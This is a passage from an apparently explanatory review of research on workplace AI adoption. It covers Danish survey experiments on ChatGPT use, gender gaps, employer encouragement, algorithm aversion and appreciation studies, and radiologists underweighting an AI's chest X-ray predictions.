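| Planned use | −0.007 | −0.014 | 0 |
| Belief about own time savings, two weeks later | −0.014 | −0.087 | +3 percentage points |
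| Actual use in those two weeks | +0.006 | +0.015 | about 0 |

The information changed workers' beliefs, and more than half of the change lasted for two weeks, but it had no clear effect on their plans or their use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that something other than ignorance was holding workers back.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but the treatment changed beliefs so little that it could hardly have produced a large change in use. Even workers who had badly underestimated ChatGPT raised their estimates by only five percentage points, or about a third of one task. Going by the standard errors, up to about one in four of the changed beliefs could have led to a new plan to use ChatGPT. Roughly the same share of workers who already expected large savings planned to use it. The experiment makes it unlikely that these workers lacked only information, but it does not show that information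 has no effect.

Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. The sceptical support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study took months to follow more of their assistant's suggestions. Workers reported their own use in the follow-up, and the ratings described the early GPT-3.5 model. Workers might respond differently to a credible report about a current system that can do much more of their job.

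### The obstacles workers named

Some workers did not plan to use ChatGPT for upcoming tasks even though they thought it could halve the time those tasks took. Humlum and Vestergaard asked them why and let them give several reasons. In 42% of cases, workers said they needed training, and in 36% they said their employer restricted use. They cited fear of losing their job or of becoming dependent on the technology in fewer than 9% of cases.

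These averages hide large differences between occupations. In the table, the second column shows how often workers did not plan to use ChatGPT where they expected a large saving, and the others show how often they gave each reason:

| Occupation | No plan to use it | Need training | Employer restrictions | Fear of being replaced | Less enjoyable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisors | 82% | 33% | 61% | 7% | 7% |
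| Legal professionals | 67% | 38% | 46% | 6% | 7% |
| Teachers | 61% | 66% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| Customer support | 49% | 37% | 16% | 24% | 21% |
| Journalists | 48% | 61% | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| Software developers | 35% | 25% | 48% | 7% | 10% |

Financial advisors and lawyers handle sensitive information, so a bank or law firm may have had good reason to keep client files out of a public chatbot. Teachers rarely faced restrictions, so lifting them would have made little difference to that group. Fear of being replaced was uncommon overall, but almost a quarter of customer support workers gave it as a reason. Some journalists and teachers expected to save time but did not want to hand over work they enjoyed.

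The list of reasons did not include worry about what a colleague or manager would think. Anyone with that concern had to choose "other" or leave it out, so the survey did not measure how common the concern was.

### What "I need training" can mean

The most common obstacle was a need for training. This is odd, because ChatGPT requires no special technical training, and Noy and Zhang's participants saved a lot of time with it minutes after signing up.

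Reluctance to try something unfamiliar may partly explain why workers held back. Among people who had never used ChatGPT, 51% said needing training was a reason for holding back, and the reason was less common among those who had tried it. They were probably not waiting for a compulsory company course, because workers who faced employer restrictions mentioned training less often than other workers (36% against 45%). Denmark has a strong tradition of workplace courses, but workers whose colleagues had attended more of them before ChatGPT appeared were no more likely to say they needed training. Women, older workers, more experienced workers and lower earners were more likely to say so.

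Among workers who had already used ChatGPT and thought it could halve their time, 13% said they needed training before using it on the job. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that these workers wanted help fitting it into their daily work. A teacher may know how to ask for a lesson plan but not how to adapt it to a particular class, or whether to trust its facts. The short introduction to GPT-4 that consultants received at Boston Consulting Group did not teach them to notice when it was wrong.

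### Why fewer women used it

Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Differences in age, experience, earnings and wealth explained little of this gap. The gap was still 12 points when Humlum and Vestergaard compared men and women at the same workplace with the same mix of tasks, so most of it was not due to women having jobs where ChatGPT was less useful.

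Women thought ChatGPT could halve their time on 33% of their tasks, about the same as men (32%), but they planned to use it for only 17% of those tasks, compared with 28% for men. Women were less certain of their estimates, and accounting for this reduced the 12-point gap by one to two points. Among workers who passed up a large time saving, women more often said they needed training (48% against 37%), while men more often mentioned employer restrictions (41% against 30%).

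The expert ratings changed women's beliefs more than men's at first. The difference disappeared within two weeks, and neither group used ChatGPT noticeably more. Women may have more to lose by using AI openly, since reviewers have been harsher on women engineers who use it than on men who do, but the Danish survey did not test this.

Later studies find a gap in many other countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. The gap appeared mainly in the occupations where AI could do the most, which may partly explain why it was so large in the 11 Danish occupations.

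*A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports on a review by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning that combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Overall, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, so men's rate was 22% higher. This relative gap narrowed to about 16% by early 2025 and then stayed there. It is not comparable with the Danish gap of 16 percentage points, which is the difference between the two rates. If 50% of women and 58% of men use AI, the relative gap is 16%, but the difference is 8 percentage points.

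### Workplaces that encouraged chatbots

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed the same 11 occupations again, this time asking about all AI chatbots, and received 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. By then, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only about 6% said their employer banned it. Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for work, compared with 47% of similar workers elsewhere (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*).

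A March 2026 revision by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, separates encouragement from training and from *enterprise chatbots*, which a company provides for its own staff:

| What the employer did | Had ever used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Provided an enterprise chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
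| All three | 93% |

The starting figure is lower than 47% because it leaves out employers that offered a chatbot or training without encouraging use. Daily use was much less common, rising from 7% among workers with no encouragement, chatbot or training to 28% among those with all three.

Encouragement requires very little of an employer, yet it was associated with a larger difference in chatbot use than an enterprise chatbot was. Encouragement may have reassured workers who were unsure whether their employer approved. But it was not randomly assigned, and some employers may have encouraged chatbot use because their staff were already keen.

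To help rule out other explanations, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation and of similar age, sex and experience. Their results held when they also accounted for the size, age and productivity of the firm. The results also held when they used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy, which matters because a keen user may be more likely to notice encouragement. These checks don't rule out every other explanation, so the 35-point difference between no support and encouragement alone may overstate the effect of encouragement. Company trials that vary encouragement or training directly can give a better answer.

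*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which combined worker and firm surveys from Europe and the United States, also found that adoption was closely linked to employer encouragement. Henseke puts more weight on workers' skills, the amount of abstract work in their jobs and how much say they have in workplace decisions. The two explanations are compatible, since an employee with the skills and freedom to experiment may need less encouragement.

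The gender gap in chatbot use was also smaller where employers supported it. Women were 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used a chatbot where employers did not encourage it, 5 points less likely where they did, and 3.6 points less likely where they provided training. But encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use. Where employers banned chatbots, use was about a third of its usual level, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 80% of the gender gap remained. They cite a vignette experiment in which male Norwegian students were more willing than female students to keep using ChatGPT after a ban, so some of the gap may come from men ignoring rules that women follow.

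### Small savings and unchanged pay

Chatbot users in the second survey reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, far less than the 15% or more found in many experiments. Users saved about 25 minutes on days they used a chatbot, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day. Savings ranged from 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers encouraged use to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not.

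Experiments usually test AI on tasks that suit it, while a real job also includes meetings, phone calls and work that depends on knowing a particular client. Like METR's developers, these workers may also have overestimated their savings. Bick and colleagues estimate similarly modest savings of 2.3% of hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, although these averages include workers who do not use AI.

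Humlum and Vestergaard used official records to check whether users gained in other ways. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The economists therefore compared how the two groups' earnings changed after that date. They found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The 2025 paper ruled out average effects larger than 1% up to June 2024, and Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects larger than 2% up to December 2024. Earnings did not change detectably even for daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

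The one difference between the groups was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other Danish workers. Part of that growth may reflect moving to a better-paid job, and too few people moved to raise average earnings.

Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other job tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. An office clerk who finishes a report 25 minutes early may therefore get another one to write for the same pay. The clerk might still like using a chatbot because it makes the work easier or more interesting. But a colleague who didn't enjoy using one, or who would first have to learn how, had little financial reason to start in 2024, even if told accurately how much time it would save.

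## Forecasters who dropped an algorithm after seeing it err

The Danish workers read how much time ChatGPT could save, but nobody showed them its mistakes. An employee who has used an AI tool for a few weeks has usually seen some, and may have given up on it as a result. The best-known experiments on this reaction used *statistical models*, formulas that turn a few facts about a case into a forecast. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) call any such formula or rule an algorithm, and cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

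*Algorithm aversion* means choosing a human forecast or judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive human errors more easily than an algorithm's. A driver who leaves the usual route and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it, but may stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake. If so, people should be willing to use an algorithm at first and drop it after seeing it err.

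### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played MBA admissions officers. They read real past students' applications, which included test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same information and told participants that thoughtful analysts had built it.

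Participants went at random into one of four groups, which differed in what they saw first:

| Group | Practice round of 15 students |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Human | Their own forecasts and the true results |
| Model | The model's forecasts and the true results |
| Model and human | Both sets of forecasts and the true results |

Everyone then made 10 official forecasts. Before starting, they had to choose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on all ten, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own earned $1.38. Neither was very accurate, with the model missing by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27.

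People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen their own forecasts do worse than the model's. Those who had seen only their own errors were not significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

Two online studies used a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants practised on 10 states and then made one paid forecast. The second online study repeated the first with 1,036 people instead of 410, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Another laboratory study returned to the task about MBA students but asked people to choose between the model's forecasts and those of a previous participant.

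The table compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who did not see the model's. The last two columns are approximate values based on the published significance tests and the assumption that about half of all participants chose the model. If the share was not close to half, the values would be slightly smaller.

| Study | Extra error in human practice forecasts | Drop in share choosing the model | Drop among those who saw the model do better |
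|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, model or oneself | 15% | 41 points | 33 points |
| Airline passengers, 410 people | 97% | 13 points | 10 points |
| Airline passengers, 1,036 people | 90% | 16 points | 12 points |
| MBA students, model or another person | 15% | 24 points | 17 points |

In the first study, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts had beaten the model in practice, so they had some reason to trust their own forecasts. The other 61 had not, yet they were still about 33 points less likely to choose the model. The drops were smaller in the airline studies, where the model made roughly half as much error as people did. This larger advantage may partly explain the smaller drops, but the participants and payments also differed. The 10-point drop in the smaller airline study is not statistically significant.

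In a study of 206 people who all saw both sets of forecasts, Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether the payment rule affected people's choices. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the dollar. The easier target made participants more confident in their own forecasts, but not in the model's.

### Why people lost confidence in the model

Participants in the first study rated their confidence in the model and in themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had not seen the model's forecasts rated it a little over 3 on average, and those who had seen them rated it about 2.5. Their confidence in themselves stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. People who had seen the model's forecasts therefore trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves. But across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the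 human forecasts.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the larger airline study, participants with no practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that people would rank 17 exactly right. The actual figures were 6 and 2. Participants who had practised halved their estimate of their own exact answers, to about 8, but this did not stop them from betting on themselves.

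Participants agreed that the model weighed information more consistently and made fewer obvious mistakes. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Over a long period, that is a fair reason to prefer a person, but it hardly applied to the MBA task because nobody learned the right answers during the ten official forecasts.

Another explanation is that people will risk a very bad forecast for the chance of an excellent one. Dietvorst and Bharti found this in later research, which Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 units, while a person misses by 2 half the time and by 22 the other half. The person's average error is 12, which is worse. But if a user feels each error in proportion to its square root, going from 2 to 3 hurts more than going from 21 to 22. The average felt error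 is then √10, or 3.16, for the algorithm and (√2 + √22) ÷ 2, or 3.05, for the person, so this user prefers the person. This risk-taking cannot fully explain the airline study, though, because participants in every group thought the model was *more* likely than a person to get a forecast exactly right.

No employer or colleague judged these choices, so worry about what others would think is an unlikely explanation too.

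### When one error is a good reason to switch

Lowering one's opinion of an algorithm after an error is not a mistake in itself. It depends on how much evidence the earlier opinion rested on. Suppose a user thinks an algorithm gets 20% of cases wrong and knows that a human gets 30% wrong. If the user's estimate is as firm as if they had watched *n* cases, the estimate after one more error should be

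(0.2 × n + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With ten cases' worth of evidence, this is like having seen 2 errors in 10 cases and then 3 in 11, so the estimate rises to 27%. The algorithm is still the better choice. With five cases' worth, 1 error in 5 becomes 2 in 6, or 33%, and switching to the human is reasonable. The dividing line is seven cases, where the two are equal. The table also shows the effect of a second error in a row:

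| Evidence behind the 20% estimate | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 33% | 43% |
| 10 cases | 27% | 33% |
| 20 cases | 24% | 27% |

The user should treat human errors in the same way. If the human's estimated error rate of 30% also rests on ten cases, one more error should raise it to 36%. Someone who updates only on the algorithm's errors will eventually drop a better forecaster for a worse one. In the MBA and airline studies, most participants who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better on the same cases. Those who still bet on their own forecasts must have started with a strong belief in their own ability or given the model's errors too much weight.

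The formula treats all errors as equally serious and unrelated to one another. A single error that could kill a patient may justify switching even if the algorithm is still better on average. Users also learn more from a fault that recurs on every case of a certain type than from one random miss. But a user who switches after little evidence stops collecting it, like the support agents who ignored their assistant from the start. Someone who has seen only five cases might do better to keep trying the algorithm on work where mistakes do little harm.

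### Letting people change the forecast

In the first experiments, people had to use either all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could correct it. In a laboratory, 288 participants forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

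Only 32% of people chose to use the model when they would have to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both of these groups made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change:

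| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Participants seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not a lot. Being allowed to move a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 62nd made almost as much difference as being allowed to move it to the 70th. Those who could change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by an average of 1.3, and those who could change them by up to 10 changed them by an average of 5.

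In a further test, the right to make small changes raised the share of people choosing an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ significantly. Being able to edit advice may therefore make people more willing to take it from any source, without removing a specific dislike of algorithms.

In these two experiments people knew the model's average error but had not yet worked with it. A third experiment tested whether 818 people would keep using the model after a round of ten forecasts and feedback on how large the errors had been. Half of them had to accept the model's forecasts in that round, while the others could change them. Over 80% of each group then chose to use the model in some form for a second round. Of those who had been free to make changes, 30% committed to using the model's forecasts unaltered,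 compared with 12% of the others. The feedback may explain part of this gap, because people who had to accept the model's forecasts never saw how bad their own would have been.

The average errors in the second round depended on the method people had chosen:

| Method | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.3 |
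| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so differences in accuracy between methods may partly reflect the skill of those who chose them. However, the researchers randomly assigned who was offered limited changes and who was offered free ones, and those offered limited changes made smaller errors overall. Limits work well when users have no information that the model lacks. A sales manager who has just heard that a large customer is leaving should be able to change a sales forecast by much more than a few per cent.

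An employer could apply these results to software that scores loan applications or predicts demand, where staff often receive a number and must accept or reject it. The results explain less about chatbots, whose output people can already edit as much as they like. The support agents could also edit their assistant's suggestions, but still ignored most of them.

### Experiments in which people preferred algorithms

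Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a seemingly opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took an average.

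Logg and colleagues measured the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves towards it:

(second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first guesses 143 pounds and changes this to 153 after the advice of 163 has moved 10 of the 20 pounds, giving a weight of 50%. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it completely. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. It appeared in three different tasks:

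| Task | Advice from "an algorithm" | Advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 45% | 30% |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether a stranger would find someone attractive, funny and good company | 38% | 26% |

Other researchers did not expect this. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list on judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected people to give 14 points less weight to the algorithm than to other people.

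People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice combined estimates from 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. They would have been most accurate if they had replaced their own guess with the combined estimate, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. They moved 24% of the way towards the single person's estimate, when moving halfway would have been most accurate. By this standard, they undervalued the algorithm's advice more than the person's, even though they followed it more.

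Professional experience reduced people's use of all advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public, using the photograph and three forecasts about world events and business. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. But the accuracy result rests on only three events. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016. The advice gave this a 12% chance and it happened, so ignoring the advice did little harm to accuracy.

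### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The most important difference between the studies is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on accuracy. Participants in the 2015 studies preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw its results, and then became less likely to choose it. Logg and colleagues complain that later researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed to find.

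People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts beforehand. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to base their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence, which would also lead people to ignore a good colleague's advice.

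Tasks also differ in whether they have a right answer that anyone can check, as a song's chart position and a man's weight do. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. Their own attraction experiment did not contradict those studies, since participants were predicting a stranger's taste instead of consulting their own.

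Experienced employees with a new AI tool are usually in a situation closer to those that reduce reliance on algorithms. They are choosing between the tool's output and their own work, they have probably seen the tool make some errors, and their professional experience may make them less open to any advice. A new recruit asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar spreadsheet function is more like Logg and colleagues' participants.

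### Later experiments and reviews

Later experiments have not found a uniform preference for humans over algorithms. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave participants the exact accuracy of a decision aid, training, and summaries of their own performance, which encouraged them to rely on the aid selectively. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied situations divided about equally. Many switched to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

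In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the conflicting results with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their theory is that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they should prefer a human.

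As the theory predicted, people preferred AI where both conditions held, by 0.27 *standard deviations* (a measure of how much individual responses vary). Elsewhere they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples of tasks for which people favour AI, such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and of tasks for which they resist it, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

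The theory can also explain the difference between the 2015 and 2019 experiments, because a visible error may convince people that an algorithm is less capable than they thought. But the evidence for it is less direct than an experiment would provide. According to MIT Sloan, coders judged how capable AI seemed in each situation and how much personal attention the task needed. The participants may have judged these differently, and tasks that need personal attention also differ from other tasks in many other ways, such as how much harm a mistake would do.

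Qin and colleagues found that people showed more appreciation of AI in what they said than in what they did. A company that surveys its staff before buying a tool may therefore overestimate how many will use it. Appreciation was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, and MIT quotes Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, as suggesting that people who fear losing their job to AI are less likely to embrace it. The country comparison is weak evidence that fear is a cause, because countries differ in many other ways.

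A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people preferred the human alternative by 0.21 standard deviations, but this preference had fallen almost to zero in the most recent years, especially when researchers asked about AI's competence. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments, and in business and management than in transport and public safety. Employees mostly encounter AI under the conditions where resistance was lowest. However, the meta-analysis covered consumers, who do not usually risk their professional reputation when they accept a recommendation.

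### Errors by chatbots and coding assistants

The meta-analyses cover many kinds of technology, and their results for algorithms that produce a number may not apply to a chatbot that writes a page of text. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tested reactions to chatbots in an online experiment with a preregistered plan. Participants read answers to five economics questions, some factual and some matters of judgement, and decided whether each answer was correct. They learned that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers. On average, they did not favour the economists.

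Antoniou separates two possible sources of aversion. People may believe that chatbots are less able, or they may dislike using them even when the answers are just as good. Better information should reduce the first but not the second. She found no sign of either, although in theory a belief that chatbots are *more* able could hide a dislike of them. Her experiment varied who had supposedly written an answer, not whether people had seen the writer make mistakes, so it tests Logg and colleagues' result more closely than Dietvorst and colleagues'.

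Participants in the 2015 experiments could easily see the model's errors because the true result appeared beside each forecast. A chatbot's market analysis comes with no true result to check it against. The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong brand strategy did not notice its error, so the error could not have discouraged them from using GPT-4 again. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more readily when the errors are hidden. For fluent text on an unfamiliar subject, over-reliance is therefore a more likely problem than avoidance.

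When users notice a chatbot's error, it may damage their trust more than a poor forecast would. A person might also miss a student's rank by 20 percentiles, but a competent lawyer does not invent court cases. Someone who finds one invented case in a chatbot's answer has good reason to check all the others.

People evidently tolerate repeated errors when each one does little harm and the tool is useful often enough. Programmers often see errors at once, because faulty code fails to run or fails a test. Yet the developers who used GitHub Copilot rejected about three-quarters of its suggestions and many kept it switched on. They could discard a bad suggestion in a second and still accept the next, while the forecasters had to commit to the model for all ten students. The support agents also came to rely more on their tool over the months, although they must have seen plenty of bad suggestions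 by then.

Because of the jagged frontier, an error in one task may also be poor evidence of how a tool will perform on another. An employee who stops using a chatbot for letters because it invents legal citations has generalised too far. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and trust the chatbot to find a legal precedent because it has written ten good letters. The updating formula works only if the user keeps a separate estimate for each kind of task.

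Statistical models in these experiments stayed the same from one forecast to the next, but companies replace chatbots every few months. Suppose an employee tried ChatGPT on ten tasks in early 2023, found four of the answers wrong and gave up, and a current model then gets five similar tasks right. If the employee treats the ten old cases as fully relevant to the current model, the estimated error rate falls from 40% to 27%. If the employee counts them as only two cases, because the technology has changed so much, it falls to 11%. An employee who never tries the new model will still believe that it gets 40% of answers wrong.

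## Whether explaining an AI system leads people to use it

An employee who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 may only need a better idea of how often current models make mistakes. *Trust* in a tool is the expectation that it will do a task well when the result is uncertain. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the tool's actual accuracy on that task. If a tool gets 90% of answers right, someone who expects 60% trusts it too little, and someone who expects 99% trusts it too much. A campaign to raise trust would help the first person but make the second even less careful.

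Researchers often infer trust from the weight people give to advice. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes experiments in which some people stopped trusting an AI after a single failure, while others trusted it too much. It gives the example of a user who estimates the chance of an event at 25%, sees the AI's estimate of 50%, and moves to 75%. Adopting the AI's estimate would have meant moving 25 percentage points, but the user moved 50, which is a weight of 200%.

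Four experiments in *Perceived Opacity Increases Workplace Algorithm Aversion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) give indirect support to the common view that people hold back from AI because they cannot see how it works. The experiments examined how people react to workplace decisions made by a human or an algorithm, and disliking a decision that an algorithm has made about oneself is different from declining to use a tool. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) lists concerns about trust and transparency among the known barriers to AI at work, and notes that explanations can build trust.

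If employees are more likely to use an AI system they understand, as is commonly thought, an employer has two remedies. It can choose an *interpretable* model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the result. Or it can keep a complex model, often called a *black box*, and attach an explanation, such as a list of the facts that most affected the result.

### A fashion company that tried two algorithms

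At Tapestry, the American company behind Coach and Kate Spade, employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on these decisions. For half of the decisions, allocators got recommendations from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of a product's sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they got recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as information such as promotions and holidays.

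Suppose the simple algorithm gave weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to the last three weeks, starting with the most recent. For a store that sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags in those weeks, it would recommend

(0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 4) = 7.6

or about 8 handbags. An allocator could check this in seconds, and could also see that the formula ignored next week's holiday. Nobody could check the machine-learning model in the same way.

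Allocators followed the machine-learning model more often than the simple model they could understand. DeStefano and colleagues found this difference even when the two models performed about equally well. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that, in those cases, allocators who overruled the simple model had more products out of stock, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

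To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple model recommended something surprising, allocators looked for the reason and often made up a story linking the sales figures to the recommendation, then overruled the model based on that story. DeStefano and colleagues call this *overconfident troubleshooting*, because the allocators thought they understood the causes of sales better than they did. The allocators could not troubleshoot the complex model in this way.

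Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. When they were unsure how many items a store needed, they took their colleagues' involvement as a sign that the model was sound. The researchers think it mattered both that colleagues had vouched for the model and that nobody could examine its reasoning for faults.

The two algorithms differed in their data, their complexity and who had helped to build them, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to interpretability. Allocators may have trusted the simple algorithm less because it ignored holidays, or because no colleague had vouched for it. A company could test the second explanation by having allocators help to develop a simple model too. The decisions also felt highly uncertain, and allocators might have behaved differently with a product that sold steadily all year. Still,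 they followed the simple model less even though they could fully understand it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that opacity is the main reason people hold back.

### Radiologists who had a more accurate AI

Radiologists have more reason than stock allocators to want an explanation, since a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability that a condition was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

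Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with one of two kinds of extra information, or with both. One kind was the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. The other was the probabilities from CheXpert, an academic AI model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues judged the radiologists' answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This standard can be wrong, but most chest conditions have no definitive test, and other ways of building the standard gave similar results.

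The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient who had it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have done so 88% of the time. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average than those who did not, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced radiologists' average error by 4%.

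Distrust does not easily explain this. Before starting, the radiologists learned how the AI was developed and how accurate it was, and looked at its output for fifty example patients. Only 16% later said it was inaccurate. They also did not ignore it, since their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions. They thought well of the AI but did not know how to combine its predictions with their own.

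### Giving an AI's prediction too little weight

Combining two probabilities is easiest with *odds*, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 (20 ÷ 80), and 90% is odds of 9. Suppose half of all patients in some group have a condition. A radiologist looks at one patient and thinks the probability is 20%, while the AI gives 90%. If the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the right way to combine them is to multiply the odds:

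0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%

Averaging the two estimates would give 55%, which is too low because the AI is surer that the patient has the condition than the radiologist is that the patient does not. If the condition were rarer, the AI's 90% would be even stronger evidence, and the calculation would have to account for that.

A person who gives evidence too little weight acts as if it were weaker than it is. Agarwal and colleagues measured this by raising each set of odds to a power:

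final odds = (own odds)ᵈ × (AI's odds)ᵇ

The correct value of both *b* and *d* is 1, and a value of 0 means ignoring that source. The researchers estimated the weights from cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI, and found that *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26. The table applies those weights to the example:

| | Weight on own reading | Weight on AI | Final probability |
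|---|---|---|---|
| Correct combination | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Typical radiologist in the experiment | 0.88 | 0.26 | 34% |
| Ignoring the AI | 1 | 0 | 20% |

The typical radiologist would move in the right direction but stop at 34%, and might send home a patient who probably has the condition. The exact weights depend on the model of the radiologists' thinking, but under two other models they also gave the AI too little weight (0.25 and 0.53).

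Seeing the AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Giving the predictions too little weight explains why the radiologists gained less than they could have. It cannot explain why they sometimes got worse, because moving even part of the way towards the right answer would still have made them more accurate.

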